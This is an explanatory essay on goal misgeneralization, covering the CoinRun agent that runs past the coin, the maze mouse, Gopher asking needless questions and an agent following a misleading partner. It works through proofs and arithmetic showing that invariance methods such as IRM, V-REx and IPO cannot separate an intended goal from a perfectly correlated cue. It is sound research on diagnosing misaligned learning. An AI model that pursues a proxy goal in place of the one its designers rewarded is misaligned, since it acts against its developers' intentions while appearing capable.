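# Why cross-environment invariance cannot separate an intended goal from a perfectly correlated cue

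## An agent that runs to the end of the level instead of the coin

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine-learning system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designer intended. In the best-known case, a video-game agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. During training, running to the end had always meant reaching the coin, so the rewards did not favor one goal over the other.

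Prediction models have a related problem, since they may rely on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer. Invariance methods address this by comparing several sources of data and keeping only the features that predict the answer in the same way in all of them. This removes a false cue that holds in one source and fails in another, but it can't remove one that holds in every source, as the end of the level did.

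### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, describes an agent that repeatedly acts on an outside world and receives an observation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over a whole attempt, called the expected return. The coin experiment discounts later rewards slightly, multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, with γ = 0.999. In games of this type, the agent plays one level at a time. A level is one concrete situation, such as a single maze, and a program can generate new levels without limit.

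The agent has no access to the definition of the reward function. It receives screen pixels as observations, along with the rewards its actions produce in the levels it plays.

### The coin and the cheese

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game built at OpenAI to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles, which kill it on contact, to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfit to their training levels to a surprising extent, and still did so noticeably with 16,000 of them. But the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the coin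 was always at the right, and an agent that had learned to seek coins would have scored similarly to one that had learned to run right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) kept the training levels as they were and changed the test levels. They trained a neural network agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else, and the coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. After training, the agent got there reliably. When the experimenters then put the coin in a random accessible place, the agent still avoided the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The result held across training runs with different random seeds.

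An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so collecting a few coins is weak evidence that it seeks them. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than that baseline implied, so the coin may still have attracted it somewhat. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication at DeepMind with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. The agent in that replication earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that any attraction was slight at most. Selected videos on the paper's companion web page show the agent dodging monsters on its way to the end of the level and then running out of time with a reward of zero.

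The second experiment of this kind uses a game in which a mouse searches a generated maze for cheese that may be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues fixed the cheese in the upper right corner during training, then varied its position again for the test. The mouse went to the upper right corner instead of the cheese. Because the layout changes from maze to maze, the mouse had to find a path to the corner and could not rely on a memorised series of moves.

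### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

A trained system can also fail in a new situation by ceasing to do anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalization, and their definition of goal misgeneralization excludes it. Goal misgeneralization occurs if an agent trained on a reward function R earns little of R in a changed situation because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward function, R′.

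Langosco and colleagues make the word "capably" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. Either it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, or it came from what they call a device, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions with no aim. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the test is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. They tried the definition on a small grid, using paths they had constructed. A path that led straight to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while one that wandered at random unless it came across a single memorised route had a probability of 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so in CoinRun the diagnosis rests on watching what the agent does.

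Shah and colleagues give a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. The system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, but behave in a way that fits some other goal. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally or to have any desire to reach it. When we say that the CoinRun agent has the goal of running right, we are describing how it behaves over many levels.

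The same trained agent can show both kinds of failure. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a three-dimensional game. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order and could be followed. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. Because it could still navigate well, it scored far lower than the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by standing still or moving at random.

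### Why the reward function is not at fault

The CoinRun agent failed even though its designer rewarded the right thing. The reward function gave 10 for the coin and nothing for the wall in both training and the test, and the agent scored badly on it in the test. This differs from reward misspecification, or specification gaming, in which an agent scores highly on a badly written reward function while doing something nobody wanted.

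In every training level, the agent earned the same score whether it was pursuing the coin or the wall behind it. If it reaches the coin after 100 steps, for example, its return is 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05, whichever of the two the network was responding to. Shah and colleagues distinguish specification gaming, in which the feedback is incorrect, from goal misgeneralization, in which the feedback is correct but compatible with more than one goal.

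### Perfect correlation

The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the agent to pursue and rewards it for, such as reaching the coin. A *cue*, often called a "proxy" or "proxy goal" in the literature, is another feature of the situation that could guide the same behaviour in training, such as the end of the level. An *environment* is a source of levels with one fixed distribution, so the CoinRun agent's 100,000 training levels all came from one environment, a generator that puts the coin at the right. Some authors instead use "environment" for a single level.

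A goal and a cue are *perfectly correlated* when pursuing either one requires the same behaviour in every situation that any training environment produces. This can be true even if the two features look nothing alike on the screen.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state a version of the condition for a single level. Let G(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ when the reward is for the goal, and C(π, θ) the expected return when the reward is for following the cue. The level is non-distinguishing if

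arg max C(π, θ) ⊆ arg max G(π, θ),

where both maxima run over all policies. In words, every policy that is best at following the cue is also best at reaching the goal. Training in such a level can never count against an agent that follows the cue perfectly. The inclusion runs in one direction only, since some policies may reach the goal equally well while disregarding the cue.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use a two-way condition called goal-environment ambiguity, in which the two goals have exactly the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. The difference hardly matters for the agent's training, because under either condition a policy that follows the cue optimally earns the maximum training return.

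Many cues are less reliable than this and accompany the goal only most of the time. Langosco and colleagues, for example, built a maze with keys and chests in which each chest takes one key to open and only opening a chest brings reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up keys was nearly always worthwhile. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half of the keys were useless. This is also goal misgeneralization, but the correlation was imperfect. The agent could observe in training that reward came when it opened a chest and not when it picked up a key.

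Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which following an imperfect cue and pursuing the goal lead to different results. A policy that always follows the cue loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is one in a thousand, the loss is at most 0.001. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that training which stops slightly short of the optimum, as all practical training does, may produce a policy that follows the cue. A method that gives the rare levels more weight can magnify the loss, and in CoinRun, including even a small share of levels with randomly placed coins greatly improved the result. When α is zero, there is no loss to magnify, so neither longer training on the same levels nor a million more levels from the same generator will help.

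### The same failure in a language model

The same problem can occur outside video games and reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples of evaluating simple expressions such as j + o − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknown letters. In each example, the computer asks for the value of one letter, then the other, and then states the answer. The model was then given new expressions with zero to three unknowns.

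When an expression had one or three unknowns, the model asked for the values it needed, which shows that it had learned more than a fixed routine of two questions. But given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after receiving a reply. The intended goal was to evaluate the expression with no more questions than necessary. The model's behaviour fitted a slightly different goal, which was to ask at least one question and then answer. The ten examples were consistent with both goals because every expression in them had at least one unknown.

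The prompt contained one piece of evidence for the intended goal. Its opening lines said that the computer gives the value of the expression once it knows the values of all the variables. For this model, this statement did not outweigh the pattern in the examples.

### The standing of the evidence

The two 2022 papers are the founding demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, and the field still treats them that way. *Institutional AI* (2026), for example, calls the coin experiment "classic". The papers show that the failure is possible but give much less evidence of how common it is, because the experimenters set up most of the cases to produce it, as Shah and colleagues themselves point out. The agent that followed its misleading partner is an exception because it came from a separate project with other aims.

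*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that many of the examples depend on very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misgeneralization a catastrophe would require. A current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. This is a reasonable objection to any forecast that rests on CoinRun alone, but it doesn't solve the problem of perfect correlation. If the rewards fit two goals and a knowledgeable system picks the right one, it does so because of what it knows, since the rewards don't distinguish between them.

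The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes two ways a system can become misaligned, meaning prone to act against the intentions of its developers or users. One is goal misspecification, where the stated goal is a poor stand-in for the intended one. The other is goal misgeneralization, which the report illustrates with the agent that ignored the coin.

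Langosco and colleagues briefly suggest that learning predictors that stay the same across diverse training environments might help a model find the true cause of its reward. Their agent trained in only one environment. A designer could add several more, with different scenery, faster enemies or longer levels, and keep only the features that predict reward in the same way in all of them. Would that distinguish the coin from the end of the level?

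## How invariance methods separate stable features from unstable ones

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization, pools all the examples and minimizes the average error over them. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate its weakness with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a network can achieve a low error by classifying the landscape, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

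Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% of those from the other. The link between cows and grass differs in strength between the countries, while cows have the same shape in both. A learner can use this difference only if the training data records which country each picture came from, so invariance methods keep the environments separate during training.

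### Direct causes and stable predictions

The idea behind invariance methods comes from causal inference. Suppose rainfall affects the size of a harvest, and the harvest affects the price of grain. In most years a low price is good evidence of a large harvest. If a government fixes the price, that evidence disappears, but the harvest responds to rain as it did before.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, built a statistical method on this asymmetry. An intervention is an outside change to the way some variable comes about, such as the government's price order. Given all of its direct causes, an outcome has the same distribution whatever interventions occur elsewhere in the system, provided that nobody intervenes on the outcome itself. In the linear case, this means that one equation holds in every environment e:

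Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ + εᵉ

Yᵉ is the outcome and Xᵉ is the list of candidate predictors. The constant μ and the coefficients γ are the same in every environment, and γ is zero for every variable outside the set of causes. The noise εᵉ has mean zero, is independent of the causes and has the same distribution in every environment. The predictors may have any distribution.

Invariant causal prediction tests, for each subset of candidate predictors, whether an equation of this form fits all the environments. It returns only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. The true set of causes passes with a high probability that the user can set, so the method seldom returns a variable that isn't a cause. The user doesn't need to know which variables the interventions affected. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of one gene varied much more after knockouts of other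 genes than without them. Once Peters and colleagues took the activity of a second gene into account, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene remained a plausible cause.

The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so the method cannot be used for large problems. It also needs variables that could plausibly be causes, which excludes the pixels of an image. Finally, it depends on differences between the environments, since many subsets can pass if the environments are alike.

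### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a version that would work with neural networks and raw images and would not require the noise to be the same in every environment. In their opening example, the outcome Y has a cause X₁ and an effect X₂. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. In one environment σ² is 10 and in the other it is 20.

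The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ and X₂ weights of about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. X₂ is by far the better predictor in both, but its best weight changes. With X₁ alone, the best weight is exactly 1 in both environments. Invariant causal prediction would still reject X₁, because the noise around the prediction is larger in the second environment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) accepts X₁, because it requires only that the best way of using a feature be the same in every environment.

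The objective has two parts, a representation Φ that turns the raw input into features and a classifier w that turns the features into a prediction:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w ∈ arg min Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e.

The sum runs over the training environments. Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. The arg min runs over all possible classifiers w̄, so the constraint requires that no other classifier on the same features would have a lower loss in any environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that the expected outcome for a given feature value must be the same in every environment where that value occurs.

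Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes the objective very hard to solve directly. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇ᵥᵥ Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ produces the prediction, and w is a number that multiplies it. The gradient ∇ᵥᵥ is the rate at which the loss changes as w moves away from 1. If scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there is nonzero and the penalty grows. The weight λ, which is zero or more, sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

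### The coloured digits

To test the penalty, Arjovsky and colleagues used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then switched a random quarter of the labels, so shape agreed with the final label 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the final label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

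| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Training average | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

A learner that maximizes average training accuracy will follow colour, which predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, rather than shape, which does so 75% of the time. Colour fails the invariance criterion because a green digit has an 80% chance of carrying the matching label in one environment and a 90% chance in the other. Shape meets the criterion because its accuracy is 75% in both. Combining the two features also fails, because when shape and colour point to the same label, that label is right 92% of the time in the first environment and 96% in the second.

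Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, simplify the problem so that the penalty is easy to calculate. Label, shape and colour each take the value −1 or +1, and the loss is half the squared error. If a predictor outputs c times the colour, its gradient in each environment is c(c − m), where m is the average product of colour and label. Since m is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, both gradients are zero only when c = 0. The best value for the pooled data, c = 0.7, gives gradients of 0.07 and −0.07. For shape, m is 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 makes the penalty zero.

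The colour predictor has a total loss of 0.51 over the two environments, compared with 0.75 for the shape predictor. The colour predictor's squared gradients add up to 0.0098, so the learner chooses shape only if λ is about 25 or more.

Pooled training on this reduced problem gives a predictor that uses both features and follows the colour when they conflict. Kamath and colleagues calculate that its loss in the test environment is 0.985, worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero. The shape predictor has a loss of 0.375 in every environment.

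The experiment with real images and neural networks gave similar results. Over ten runs, pooled training averaged 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. With the IRM penalty, the figures were 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey images, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.0% in the test environment. The penalty worked because the link between colour and label was ten percentage points stronger in one training environment than in the other.

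### Equal losses

Another way to detect an unstable feature is to compare how well the model does in each environment. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalize differences in the loss itself. The simpler of their two methods, V-REx, minimizes

β · Var(R₁(θ), …, Rₘ(θ)) + Σₑ Rₑ(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, Rₑ(θ) for its average loss in environment e, and m for the number of training environments. Var is the variance of the m losses. The weight β is zero or more, and setting it to zero gives ordinary pooled training.

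If the loss is the error rate, the colour rule has losses of 0.20 and 0.10, which sum to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule has a loss of 0.25 in both environments, which gives a sum of 0.50 and a variance of zero. The shape rule therefore has the lower total, the sum plus β times the variance, once β exceeds 80. The method allows a higher loss in the environment where the model did best to get more even results. On the coloured digits, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment.

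The two penalties can give different results. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the correct prediction has an average squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The variance penalty penalizes the correct prediction for this difference, while the gradient penalty does not. V-REx did better when the mix of inputs also changed between environments, for instance when some digits were more common in one than in the other.

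### Failures when the cue does vary

Even when colour varies between the training environments, the practical penalties don't always find the stable feature. In a second example by Kamath and colleagues, shape is right 90% of the time in both environments, while colour is right 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. When colour's accuracy drops to 10% in the test, the truly invariant predictor has a loss of 0.18, the predictor from pooled training has 0.28, and the predictor that satisfies IRM's simplified constraint, with w as a single number, has 0.38. Kamath and colleagues prove that failures of this kind can persist even with infinitely many training environments.

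Choosing the weights λ and β is also difficult, because it has to be done without seeing the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods under this restriction using their benchmark suite, DomainBed, and found that none reliably beat pooled training. When Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, it scored 52.1%, compared with 51.8% for IRM and 52.0% for pooled training.

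*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports worse results from a rerun with the same colour rates and 5,000 images per training environment. Pooled training reached 27.2% test accuracy, and IRM scored lower. The best method in the comparison, which infers from the data which kind of invariance to enforce, reached 45.2%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

### One policy that is optimal everywhere

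An agent's observation can take the place of the image, its action the place of the predicted label, and its return the place of the loss. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, made this substitution in the IRM objective. They use the word "domain" for an environment. Their method, IPO, looks for a representation Φ of the observation and an action-predictor π that turns the representation into an action:

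maximize Σ_d R^d(π∘Φ) over Φ and π,

subject to π ∈ arg max R^d(π̄∘Φ) for every training domain d.

R^d is now the expected return in domain d, so higher is better. The constraint requires a single action-predictor to be optimal in every training domain, given what the representation Φ retains. If the best action for a given feature value differs between two domains, no single predictor can be optimal in both, so Φ has to drop or change that feature.

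To solve the problem, Sonar and colleagues adapted a technique from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020). Each training domain becomes a player with its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. Each player in turn adjusts its policy to raise the averaged policy's return in its own domain. Play settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its policy alone. Under mild technical conditions, these equilibria correspond exactly to the policies that satisfy the constraint. In practice the algorithm only approximates an equilibrium. In most of Sonar and colleagues' experiments, Φ also left the observation unchanged, so the policies themselves had to learn to ignore irrelevant features.

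The main illustration of IPO is a small grid world in which a robot must fetch a key, use it to open a door and reach a goal in another room. The reward is 1 − 0.9t/250 if the robot reaches the goal after t steps, and zero if it runs out of time. The robot trained on 48 levels, half with red keys and half with green, and was then tested with grey keys. The simulator encodes red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so grey was far outside the training range. Both IPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the pooled levels, earned an average reward of 0.94 on the training colours. With grey keys, the average fell to 0.80 for PPO and 0.85 for IPO.

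A gap of 0.05 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.12 across PPO's ten training runs. IPO's standard deviation was 0.03, and this greater consistency is arguably the more impressive result. The key's appearance varied during training while its function stayed the same, which gave the method variation it could use to separate the two. Colour was also only a distraction in this task, whereas the end of the level in CoinRun gives the agent a different place to go.

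In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm with a hook had to open doors. Training used doors with hinge friction of 0 and 0.1, and the test used values from 1.1 to 1.5. At the highest friction, IPO opened 81.0% of the doors and PPO 78.2%, a difference well within the spread between runs. The learned techniques differed more clearly. IPO learned to hook the handle in all five runs, but in three of five runs PPO learned to push with the outside of the hook, which works on a loose hinge but is less reliable on a stiff one. Here the training domains differed in hinge friction, the property that makes pushing unreliable, though only slightly.

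### Features that predict reward and dynamics

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applies invariance to a model of the world instead of to the choice of action. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard way to describe a reinforcement learning problem mathematically. It consists of a set of states and actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward. In a block MDP, the agent cannot see the state directly, but each observation corresponds to only one state. Zhang and colleagues consider families of environments that share the same states, dynamics and rewards and differ only in how the states look. For a robot that washes dishes, the position of the plates is part of the state, while the wallpaper can change from kitchen to kitchen without affecting the task.

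The aim is to keep the features that predict both the reward and the next state in the same way in every environment. Keeping only the features that determine the immediate reward isn't enough. In a common test problem, a cart must balance a pole, and the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. But future rewards also depend on how fast each is moving. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the right set is the variables that determine the reward and all of their ancestors, meaning the variables that influence them directly or through others.

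When the variables are given and the relations are linear, invariant causal prediction can find this set. The algorithm first searches for the causes of the reward, then for the causes of those causes, and continues until it finds no new ones. For images, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network with two parts. One part encodes the features that all the environments share and is trained to predict the reward. The other encodes the features specific to each environment, and the two together are trained to predict the next observation. A separate classifier is trained to predict the environment from the shared features, while the network is trained to make that prediction as uncertain as possible.

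One experiment used a simulated running animal in front of backgrounds of different colours. A model trained with the invariance method on two backgrounds predicted movement against new backgrounds better than a model trained on the pooled data. The method failed with a single training background because there was no second one to compare it with. When the camera angle changed instead, the model's errors still grew on the new view, but more slowly than those of the alternatives.

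The cart and pole task was a closer parallel to the coloured digits. Zhang and colleagues added misleading copies of the state to the agent's observation and multiplied them by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test. They also added noise to the true state, which made the learner more likely to rely on the clean copies. Their method lost much less performance in the test than pooled training or IRM did. This was possible because the multiplier had changed between the training environments. Krueger and colleagues also added misleading features to two simulated control tasks and found that their method outperformed IRM and pooled training.

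IPO searches only for the causes of successful actions, so it doesn't need a model of how the world works. Sonar and colleagues suggest that finding these causes may be considerably simpler than learning such a model. The block-MDP approach learns more about the world, but it assumes that whatever varies between environments has no effect on the reward.

### When an agent needs invariance at all

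In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) study invariance in contextual bandits, problems in which an agent observes a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. They argue that invariance matters only if something relevant is hidden. In their example, a hidden quantity U adds to the reward for the first action and subtracts from the reward for the second. The agent sees a signal equal to γU plus noise. If γ is 1 in training, a positive signal is a good reason to choose the first action. If γ is −1 in another environment, the same policy tends to lower the reward. A policy that relies only on a second observed variable, whose relation to the reward is stable, avoids the problem.

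If the observed variables explain all the differences in reward between environments, pooled training is already optimal. This result assumes that every environment can produce every possible observation. CoinRun's screen shows both the coin and the wall, but the game does not meet this condition because the training generator always places them together.

### Later methods for agents

The experiments of 2019 and 2020 are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers have applied the idea to other kinds of learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, classifies the block-MDP method as causal reinforcement learning and describes a successor by Bica and colleagues (2021) for agents that learn by imitation. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) use a causal-invariance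 penalty when inferring a reward function from expert behaviour. Policies trained on the resulting reward functions did better when the environment's dynamics changed.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) presents a method for training vision-language-action models, which control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model learns to predict a compact description of what will happen next while suppressing visual factors irrelevant to the task. In a simulated benchmark with changes of camera, lighting, background and sensor noise, the method had the highest average success rate among comparable methods that used the same inputs.

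Language-model agents also pick up false cues. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent was trained with reinforcement learning to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical questions with a Python interpreter. The factual questions in training included a pair of irrelevant, empty answer tags. When the experimenters added the same tags to a mathematical question, the agent called the search tool, even though the question required running code.

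## Why a perfectly correlated cue passes every invariance test

Invariance methods drop a cue when its link to the right answer changes between training environments. In the coloured digits, that link changed by ten percentage points. If every cow in the photographs from both countries had stood on grass and every camel on sand, the landscape would have predicted the animal equally well in both, and comparing the countries would have given no reason to ignore it.

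The end of the level in CoinRun is a perfectly correlated cue, and no comparison across the training environments can separate it from the intended goal. If a policy that seeks the goal and one that follows the cue act the same way in every situation the training environments produce, any objective computed from their behaviour and rewards in those environments gives both the same score.

### The proof

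Let π_G be a policy that pursues the goal and π_C a policy that follows the cue. Assume the two policies choose each action with the same probability after any sequence of observations, actions and rewards that can occur in any of the m training environments. Let Pₑ(π) be the probability distribution over complete episodes, with all their observations, actions and rewards, when policy π acts in environment e.

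We first show by induction that Pₑ(π_G) = Pₑ(π_C) in every environment. The environment draws the level and the first observation before the agent acts, so episodes start with the same distribution under both policies. Suppose the distributions agree up to some step. By assumption, the policies then choose the next action with the same probabilities. The next observation and reward depend on the state of the level and on the action, but not on the agent's reason for choosing it. The distributions therefore agree one step further, and so on to the end of the episode.

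Now take any training objective J that depends only on these distributions:

J(π) = F(P₁(π), …, Pₘ(π)).

F receives the same inputs from both policies, so J(π_G) = J(π_C). This holds for any function F, including an average, a worst case, or a penalty on differences between environments.

If two prediction models give the same output for every training input, they have the same loss on every training example, so any statistic of those losses is also the same.

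Training algorithms try random actions, so agents often learn from situations that neither policy would enter by itself. The correlation is perfect only if seeking the coin and running to the end require the same actions in these situations too.

### The penalties and the policy constraint

In invariant risk minimization, the penalty comes from a gradient in each environment. If the loss is half the squared error, this gradient is the average of f(x)·(f(x) − y), where f(x) is the model's output and y is the right answer. The gradient depends on the model only through its outputs, so two models with the same outputs get the same penalty, whatever its weight λ. The variance penalty uses only the average loss in each environment, which is also the same for both models.

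The policy constraint of Sonar and colleagues needs a separate check because whether a policy meets it depends on what the policy's representation Φ retains, as well as on what the policy does. Suppose one representation keeps the positions of the coin and the obstacles, and another keeps the positions of the end wall and the obstacles. When the coin is always at the end, the quickest safe run to it earns as much as any policy can. No other policy built on either representation can do better, so this run meets the constraint with either one and earns the same total return.

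The result also holds for policies that aren't optimal. If each feature determines the other throughout training, any policy that uses the coin's position can be rewritten to use the wall's position, and vice versa. The two representations therefore support the same policies, so either both meet the constraint or neither does. The same reasoning applies to the original constraint in invariant risk minimization.

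Invariant causal prediction, the older statistical method, would instead return neither the coin nor the end of the level. It returns only variables that belong to every set that passes its test, and the set containing only the coin passes, as does the set containing only the end of the level. This result reflects the ambiguity better than an arbitrary choice would, but it doesn't tell an agent where to go.

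### More environments with the same coincidence

If a designer adds another environment in which the coin again lies at the end of every level, the two policies act alike there too, so the proof applies to m + 1 environments as it did to m. The designer could add a thousand such environments with different scenery, faster enemies, longer levels and weaker gravity, and the objective would still give both policies the same score.

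This variety will probably make the agent more skilful, and comparing the generators may eliminate other cues, such as a background colour that accompanied the coin in only some of them. But a single generator that sometimes put the coin elsewhere would do more to separate the coin from the end of the level than the other thousand combined.

### CoinRun worked by hand

Suppose two sets of CoinRun levels, A and B, come from different generators, and every level has its coin at the end. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the coin-seeker and the end-runner always survive and that later rewards are not discounted. Each policy then earns 10 in A and 10 in B. Their average returns are equal, neither return varies between the sets, and reaching the end always brings the reward.

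Now move the coin elsewhere in 20% of the levels in B, and suppose that the end-runner hits 30% of these displaced coins by chance. The coin-seeker still earns 10 in both sets. The end-runner earns 10 in A, but its average return in B is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 8.6.

A method that predicts reward from features can detect the change. In 100 levels from B, the end-runner finds the coin at the end in 80 and hits a displaced coin in 6, which finishes the level early. In the other 14, it reaches the end and gets no reward. Reaching the end is therefore rewarded 80 times out of 94, or about 85%, compared with 100% in A. Touching the coin brings the full reward every time in both sets.

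The gradient penalty detects this difference. If the reward counts as 1 and a predictor outputs c whenever the agent reaches the end, its gradient is c(c − 1) in A and about c(c − 0.85) in B. Both gradients are zero only when c = 0, which means the predictor ignores the end of the level. The variance penalty is also higher for the end-runner, whose returns of 10 and 8.6 have a variance of 0.49, than for the coin-seeker, whose returns have a variance of zero.

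The policy constraint may fail to detect the change. An agent whose representation shows the obstacles and the end of the level but no coins could search the levels in B for coins it cannot see, but in the real game a search takes time and exposes the agent to enemies. With the discount factor of 0.999 from the original experiment, a search that delayed the agent by 200 steps would reduce the reward by about 18% in the levels where the coin is at the end. Averaged over B, the agent would lose about 1.4, which is roughly the most it could gain by finding every displaced coin it would otherwise have missed. If no search raises the agent's expected reward, running to the end is its best available policy in both A and B. The same action-predictor is then optimal in both sets, so the representation without coins meets the constraint.

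The coin-blind agent still loses, because its total return over the two sets is 18.6 and the coin-seeker's is 20. But ordinary training on the pooled levels compares the same totals and also selects the coin-seeker, so the invariance constraint adds nothing. The constraint would reject the coin-blind representation only if the two sets called for different actions. For example, if most of the coins in B lay behind the starting point, a coin-blind agent should run right in A and left in B, and no single action-predictor could be optimal in both.

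### Noisy goals and imperfect cues

In CoinRun, touching the coin completely determines the reward. In the coloured digits, shape, the feature the designer wanted the model to use, agreed with the label only 75% of the time. This difference matters greatly when the cue is equally reliable in both environments.

| Accuracy of the goal feature in both environments | Accuracy of the cue in the first and second environments | Is the cue's best use the same in both? | Result |
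|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% and 90% | No | A strong enough invariance penalty selects the goal feature |
| 75% | 85% and 85% | Yes | The learner follows the cue whenever the two conflict |
| 75% | 100% and 100% | Yes | The learner uses the cue alone |
| 100% | 90% and 90% | Yes | Average performance selects the goal feature |
| 100% | 100% and 85% | No | Average performance selects the goal feature, and an invariance penalty can add to its lead |
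| 100% | 100% and 100% | Yes | The two tie |

The first two rows describe the same pooled data. If the environments are equally large, a cue that is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other is right 85% of the time overall. The best colour predictor for the pooled data therefore has the same loss in both rows, and that loss is lower than the best shape predictor's. In the first row, the colour predictor also incurs a gradient penalty, which reverses the ranking if λ is large enough. In the second row, its gradient is zero in both environments, so no value of λ can reverse the ranking.

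In the second row, a learner that can combine the features does even better. When shape and colour point to the same label, that label is right about 94% of the time, and when they disagree, colour is right about 65% of the time. Both figures are the same in the two environments, so the combination is also invariant. If a test reversed the link between colour and label, this model would go wrong in much the same way as one trained on pooled data.

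In the third row, the cue predicts the label perfectly and the goal feature does not. This is worse for the designer than a tie, because a bias toward the goal feature would now have to overcome a difference in accuracy.

The fourth row corresponds to CoinRun with the coin displaced in 10% of the levels in both sets. If the end-runner again hits 30% of the displaced coins, its average return is 9.3 in both A and B, so the variance penalty is zero. The end-runner then scores below the coin-seeker only because the coin-seeker's average return is 10.

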